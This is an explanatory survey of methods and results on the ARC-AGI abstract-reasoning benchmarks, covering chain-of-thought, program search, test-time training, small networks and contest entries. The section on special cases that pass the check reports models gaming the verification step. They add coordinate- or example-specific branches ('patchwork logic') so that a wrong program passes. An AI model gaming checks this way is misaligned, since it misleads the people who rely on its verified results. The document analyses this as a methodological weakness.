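Chain-of-thought prompting may require a skill the model never learned. Without training in that skill, a model tends to write down the first rule it generates and continue with it, as Llama did with its program. Training that rewards correct answers should favour chains in which the model finds a contradiction and tries another rule, because those chains are rewarded more often. That would explain why chain-of-thought no longer hurt performance in R1 and improved it in later models.

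The effect of reasoning length is harder to interpret. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with length, peaks and then falls, and that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones. But hard problems lead to both long chains and wrong answers, so the second finding doesn't show that length caused the errors. The 1,000-token limit is better evidence because it changed the length directly. It raised o3's chess score by 13 points, possibly because o3 replaced simple rules with elaborate ones when it reasoned for longer.

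If so, the decisive factor is whether a model tests its rule on every demonstration and then stops at a simple rule that fits. This is still a conjecture, because none of these studies counted how many demonstrations a model checked in its chain of thought before answering. The open-weight models' reasoning is available, however, so these checks could be counted.

Nobody appears to have repeated either 2025 study on the models of late 2026. The closest recent test is *SyntaxBench* (2026), which switches reasoning on and off in the same model. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way on most of the tasks. The tasks involve manipulating characters, and the models could already do them almost perfectly, so reasoning had little room to improve the scores and could introduce errors. Reasoning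 appears to help when a model has to discover the rule. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on Beger and colleagues' five uses of a rule when it had no thinking budget.

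## Does test-time search or training close the gap?

Test-time search and test-time training have both raised scores a lot, especially for models that do poorly end-to-end. But checking rules against the demonstrations doesn't eliminate unintended rules that also fit them, and test-time training provides no better way to identify which fitting rule the designer meant.

### The search loop

In test-time search, a language model reads the demonstrations and writes a candidate rule, usually as a short Python program, instead of an answer. It does this many times, with some randomness so that the candidates differ. An interpreter runs each program on every demonstration. If any output is wrong, the system either discards the program or returns it to the model for revision, along with the expected and actual outputs. The system then runs the surviving programs on the test input and submits the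 most common output. On the grid puzzles, it can also submit the second most common.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs independently, each with a 2% chance of being correct, and 0.5% of the wrong ones happen to pass every demonstration. The chance that at least one program is correct is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

On average, 2 correct programs and 0.49 wrong ones (98 × 0.005) pass the check, so about 80% of those that pass are correct. A model that finds the rule only one time in fifty could therefore still solve most puzzles.

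With 1,000 samples, at least one program is almost certain to be correct, but the share of correct survivors stays at 80% because the number of wrong survivors grows too. Voting helps because the 20 or so correct programs all give the same test output, while the 5 or so wrong ones may give outputs that differ from one another.

### When samples share an error

Real samples aren't independent, because they come from one model reading one prompt. Suppose the model writes a correct program 4% of the time on half of the puzzles and never on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 100 samples now include a correct program for only 49% of puzzles, and more samples can't raise this above 50%. On the half that the model can't solve, at least one wrong program still passes the check about 39% of the time.

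Voting can also fail when wrong programs share the same error. Suppose the wrong programs that pass all come from one puzzle in 200, and they all follow the same unintended rule. On that puzzle, 98 wrong programs outvote 2 correct ones. With a second attempt, the system still solves the puzzle if the correct output comes second in the vote.

Nguyen and Trinh measured how reliable the check is. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model, answer each of the 172 test inputs in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set twice and write its rule as a program after each answer. Of the 344 programs, 98 reproduced every demonstration, and 76 of those (78%) also gave the right test output. Only 36% of the grids the model wrote directly were right. Part of this difference is probably because easier puzzles are more likely to yield a passing program. Still, preferring the outputs of programs that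 passed the check over direct answers raised the model's score from 49.9% to 54.0%.

The other 22 passing programs fit every demonstration and were still wrong, so unintended rules are a regular cost of this method.

### From sampled programs to evolved instructions

The early systems used a simple version of the loop. In Hypothesis Search (2023), a language model proposes several rules in English and turns each into a Python program for an interpreter to check. Qiu and colleagues added rounds of revision in the same year.

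In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt sampled many Python programs per puzzle from GPT-4o and kept the ones that reproduced the demonstrations. The title of his write-up, listed in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), gives the score as 50%, compared with about 5% for GPT-4o end-to-end. The scores may come from different sets of puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

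BARC, another 2024 project, combined induction with transduction. As Nguyen and Trinh describe it, a language model wrote new puzzle generators based on a few seed programs, and the researchers used the results to train one model that writes programs and another that writes the output grid directly. Both are useful because an interpreter can check a program, while a model that writes the grid directly doesn't have to code rules that are easy to see but awkward to program.

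By 2025, the leading systems evolved their candidates, repeatedly generating new ones and using the check results to improve them. Pang's system evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable pieces. Jeremy Berman's earlier system also used Python, but his 2025 version evolves instructions in English. These are the scores that developers or ARC Prize reported for the main search systems. A dash means the sources here give no score.

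| Date | System | Underlying model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Greenblatt, sampled programs | GPT-4o | 50% | — |
| 2025 | Pang, evolved programs | Grok-4 | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| 2025 | Berman, evolved instructions | Grok-4 | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, refinement system | Gemini 3 Pro | — | 54% |

English instructions can't be checked exactly. A language model has to apply them to the demonstrations, and it can reject a correct rule because it misapplied it. Berman's scores were still slightly higher than Pang's, which suggests that losing the exact check does little harm when the model follows instructions well, though the two systems differ in other ways.

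SOAR, also from 2025, uses search to improve the model itself. It fine-tunes a language model on records of its own searches, so that later searches start from better guesses. ARC Prize (2025) reports that this brought open-source systems up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. (Chollet and colleagues write that SOAR improved performance "by up to 52%", which would be a different result.)

### How long the lead from outside search lasted

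Chollet and colleagues verified that Poetiq's system, a refinement loop that runs outside the model, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that searches for answers in several modalities and judges the full reasoning behind them. In February 2026, the system scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score at the time.

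Models without an outside search caught up quickly. In the same month, Land listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% for $15.72 per puzzle, which matches Poetiq's score at half the cost. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%. Chollet and colleagues had predicted that developers would build such refinement into their commercial systems. Whether or not they did, outside search seems only to have reached these scores a few months before better-trained models could.

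### Training on the demonstrations

Test-time training revises the network's weights instead of the text of a program. To get a training signal from a few demonstrations, a system can hide the output of one and train the network to predict it from the others. With the number lists, it might hide the output for [8, 3, 6] and show the other two pairs. The system then makes many altered copies of the puzzle.

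Nguyen and Trinh describe the procedure that NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, uses for each puzzle:

1. The system attaches an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights, to a 4-billion-parameter model that writes grids. It trains the adapter on 128 altered copies of the puzzle, combining 8 rotations and reflections with 16 ways of swapping the colours.
2. It presents each test input in 16 altered versions.
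3. For each version, it builds possible output grids symbol by symbol and drops any partial grid whose probability falls below 20%.
4. It reverses the alterations, so that it can compare the finished grids, and measures how probable the network finds each one in 8 further versions.
5. It gives each grid a score and submits the best two.

The score of a grid y is

score(y) = hits(y) − L(y),

where hits(y) is the number of times the search found the grid, and L(y) is its average negative log-probability in the further versions. A grid scores well if it turns up often and remains probable when the puzzle looks different.

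No step produces an explicit rule, so there is no rule to test on the demonstrations. The altered versions of the puzzle partly make up for this missing test, and they also affect the choice among rules that fit. Suppose a network gives some probability to both "take the second element" and "take the middle element". On [5, 0, 6, 2, 9], these rules give 0 and 6. If every list in the puzzle is reversed, both rules still fit the demonstrations, but "second" gives 2 while "middle" gives 6 again. Across the two versions, 6 gets support twice, and 0 and 2 get it once each.

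The procedure therefore favours rules that don't depend on direction, which helps if the designer meant "middle" and hurts if the designer meant "second". The developers built in this preference, and the demonstrations provide no evidence for it.

Test-time training itself seems to help. Nguyen and Trinh found that the released NVARC model solved 2 of 30 artificial puzzles without it and 6 with it. On 18 test inputs from the public evaluation set, the model solved 2 without it and 3 with it, too small a difference to mean much. *ARCANA* (2026) reports that its 48-million-parameter system, which also writes programs, scores 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and loses 7.5% without test-time training.

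### New combinations of familiar steps

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compared program search with test-time training under controlled conditions. The training data covered 14 tasks made from simple operations, such as flipping a grid, shifting it by one cell and turning its coloured cells green. The seven test tasks mostly combined the same operations in new ways, such as flipping the grid horizontally, shifting it right and then flipping it vertically. Each method was given ten puzzles per task and three minutes per puzzle.

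Ouellette's search system, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. A neural network proposes an instruction, the system runs it immediately, and the network uses the resulting grid to propose the next one. The system keeps unfinished programs in a queue ordered by probability, so it can go back to an earlier program if the current one fails.

| Method | Median success on the new tasks |
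| --- | --- |
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| Original GridCoder, which doesn't run unfinished programs | 43% |
| Open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with GPT-4.1-mini | 14% |
| GridCoder 2's network without the search | 10% |
| Test-time training, with no pretraining | 10% |

The comparison between GridCoder 2 and its own network without search is strong evidence for search, because both use the same network. The comparison with test-time training is harder to generalize, because Ouellette started the test-time-trained network from random weights to control what it had seen, whereas the contest entries that popularized test-time training start from a pretrained model.

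Once the pretrained weights and the usual altered copies were restored, the model scored 90% with test-time training and 50% without it. But the altered copies revealed some of the answers. One of the seven tasks was to shift the grid left, and mirroring a training puzzle that shifts right produces one that shifts left. The altered copies alone raised success on that task from 0% to 90%.

Ouellette concludes that test-time training mostly brings out knowledge the model already had from earlier training. The results fit this conclusion but don't rule out some learning at test time. On the flip-shift-flip task, the pretrained model scored 10% without test-time training and 80% with it. Unless we know everything in the pretraining data, it's hard to say whether the model recalled that combination or learned it from the demonstrations.

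GridCoder 2 has a severe limit of its own because it can only find programs that its language can express. Ouellette estimates that programs in this language could solve at most 18 of the 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of them, or 1.5% of the whole set.

Some of GridCoder 2's successes also rely on unintended rules that the check accepted. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to flip the grid and shift it right, leaving the left column black. GridCoder 2 left out the instruction that blanks this column because the example didn't require it. Ouellette counts this as a more efficient program, but it would fail on a grid with coloured cells in that column.

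### Very small networks

Several systems from 2025 learn almost entirely from the puzzles themselves. Chollet and colleagues gave first prize for papers to one of them, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the 7-million-parameter network that Mondorf and colleagues also trained. TRM starts with a draft of the output grid and revises it up to 16 times, keeping a separate record of its intermediate state. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

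CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. It looks for weights that give the shortest description of the puzzle. This applies the simplicity criterion to a network, so there is no need to choose a programming language, but the network's design still affects which rules count as simple. CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

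In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. The training data included the evaluation puzzles, with their test outputs hidden, and the network learned a separate embedding for each puzzle. The network scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

These results are good evidence that moderate scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't require a large language model or its knowledge of the world. They are weaker evidence that the networks find general rules, because all three did far worse on ARC-AGI-2. In Mondorf and colleagues' tests, TRM also almost never solved all ten test inputs of a puzzle. Small networks have kept improving, though. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026.

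### The offline contests

The ARC Prize contests test these methods on modest hardware. In 2025 and 2026, each entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden puzzles.

Test-time training did best at first. In 2024, a team called the ARChitects used it to score 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2025, the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC won with 24.03% by combining the ARChitects' approach with many artificial puzzles. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model that repeatedly refines a whole grid. MindsAI came third with 12.64%, using test-time training.

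ARC Prize set a target of 85% on the private set for 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed it, led by Yi-Chia Chen, who scored 91.25% under the team name Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Neither account explains how the winning system worked. Faisal credits the year's results to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe almost any method in this section. The winning code is public, so others can find out how much of the score came from search, from test-time training or from a better underlying model.

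In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh scored lower but recorded where their gains came from. They built three systems and ran them on the 120 semi-private puzzles under contest limits.

| Underlying model | Early score | Later score | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter grid model | 28.96% | 33.06% | More training on real puzzles, better use of the time limit |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% | Checked programs, better use of the time limit |
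| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.00% | 56.67% | A smaller memory footprint, checked programs |

The system in the first row relies on test-time training, and its two scores are averages over several runs. The other two systems reason at length and check programs. The best reasoning system scored more than 20 points higher, but its model is about 30 times as large, so the difference doesn't show which method is better.

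Computing time limited all of them. Qwen3.8-27B could write only about 62,000 tokens per test input within twelve hours. When it reached its thinking limit and had to answer at once, it was right only 8% of the time in one offline test. Extra checking can therefore lower the score. Asking for the program in a separate request reduced it from 26.81% to 21.39%, because rereading the earlier reasoning took almost two of the twelve hours. Writing the program in the same request as the answer used only 4.5% of the tokens. On the public puzzles, this corrected the answers for 9 of 172 test inputs and made no correct answers wrong.

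Programs can also help when a model solves one test input of a puzzle but misses the next. Once Flash-Next found a passing program for one input, the system could run it on the puzzle's other inputs.

In the final version, Flash-Next could test its program up to twice before answering and see which demonstrations the program got wrong. The earlier version checked programs only after answering. In a rehearsal on the public set, the final version had solved seven more test inputs than the earlier one after about six hours, but only one more by the end (104 against 103 of 172), so checking sooner seems to have mostly saved time.

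Nguyen and Trinh also tried to improve the models by training them on artificial puzzles before the contest. They generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules and required the examples in each puzzle to rule out the closest competing rules. Training on these didn't improve the grid model's score on real puzzles. Training on another set of artificial puzzles raised accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%, but the number of real test inputs solved fell from 9 to 8 out of 47.

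That result is useful for the dispute over familiarity with ARC because it shows that practising on huge numbers of puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to ARC, even when the format is the same. But NVARC's original model had done well after learning mostly from artificial puzzles that a language model wrote, so the kind of practice matters a lot.

### Special cases that pass the check

Revision can weaken the check it relies on, because a model that sees exactly which cells are wrong can add a special case for them without finding a better rule. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) calls this "patchwork logic" and gives the example of code that has separate branches for particular coordinates or examples. Such code works much like the lookup rule for the number lists.

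In the earlier illustration, 0.5% of wrong programs passed, and 80% of the programs that passed were correct. If patching let 5% of wrong programs pass, 4.9 wrong programs would pass for every 2 correct ones, and only 29% of those that passed would be correct. Revision also repairs some programs that were nearly right, so whether it helps overall depends on the model. When Nguyen and Trinh showed a model the errors in its best program, it solved 8 more test inputs and failed 1 that it had solved before.

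One safeguard is to keep one demonstration out of the revision loop and use it only for a final test. But if there are only three demonstrations, this leaves two to infer the rule from.

### Rules that no interpreter can run

Search with an exact check also requires a rule that a computer can run, and sometimes the model can't write working code. To save memory, Nguyen and Trinh removed 224 of the 512 "experts", or specialised subnetworks, from each layer of Flash-Next. With one choice of which experts to remove, the model still solved grids about as well as before, but 91 of its 248 programs didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors. Restoring eight experts per layer that were important for writing programs fixed most of the problem.

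Zhu tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver uses a few translated examples to infer how an unfamiliar language works. The test didn't allow code, so a separate model call had to apply the written rule. In the self-refinement method, a model wrote a rule and revised it up to five times based on where it failed on the examples.

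Zhu's alternative, Hourglass Reasoning, divides the work among model calls that share no conversation. One call describes how to read the inputs and notes what it finds in each example. A second uses the description and notes to write the rule, and the system then discards the notes. A third turns the description and rule into code or, for the language puzzles, a written plan. If the result fails on an example, a new call revises the description and rule and rewrites the plan from scratch.

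The table shows the share of language puzzles solved in a single run and in at least one of up to five runs.

| Method | GPT-5.5, one run | GPT-5.5, any of five | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, any of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 58.3% | 67.4% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Self-refinement | 25.0% | 27.8% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| Hourglass | 46.5% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 79.9% |

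Self-refinement roughly halved accuracy. Hourglass recovered most of the loss, but it beat the original prompt only when Gemini was run five times. A real system would also need a way to tell which of the five answers was right.

GPT-5.5's self-refinement runs mostly failed on the same puzzles. If the failures had been independent, a 25% success rate would have meant that 76% of the puzzles were solved at least once in five runs, but only 27.8% were. Zhu suggests that putting a rule into words loses details, and that each revision loses more. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models often did worse when they had to reason in writing first.

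On ARC-AGI-2, where the models could write code, Hourglass beat self-refinement 60.6% to 51.9% with GPT-5.5 and 62.4% to 54.4% with Gemini, in single runs. But it used about three times as many tokens with GPT-5.5 and twice as many with Gemini, so extra computation could explain some of the gain.

Zhu's ablations suggest that using separate conversations matters more than writing down the rule. When a model produced the same description and rule within a single conversation, accuracy fell to 41.5% for GPT-5.5 and 31.6% for Gemini, well below ordinary self-refinement. When the calls stayed separate but the revising call didn't see the description or rule, GPT-5.5 lost 2.5 points and Gemini gained 10.4.

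The name "bottleneck" is slightly misleading, because every call also sees the original examples and doesn't have to rely on the compressed rule. Perhaps the main benefit is that a model starting afresh is less likely to keep patching a bad first guess.
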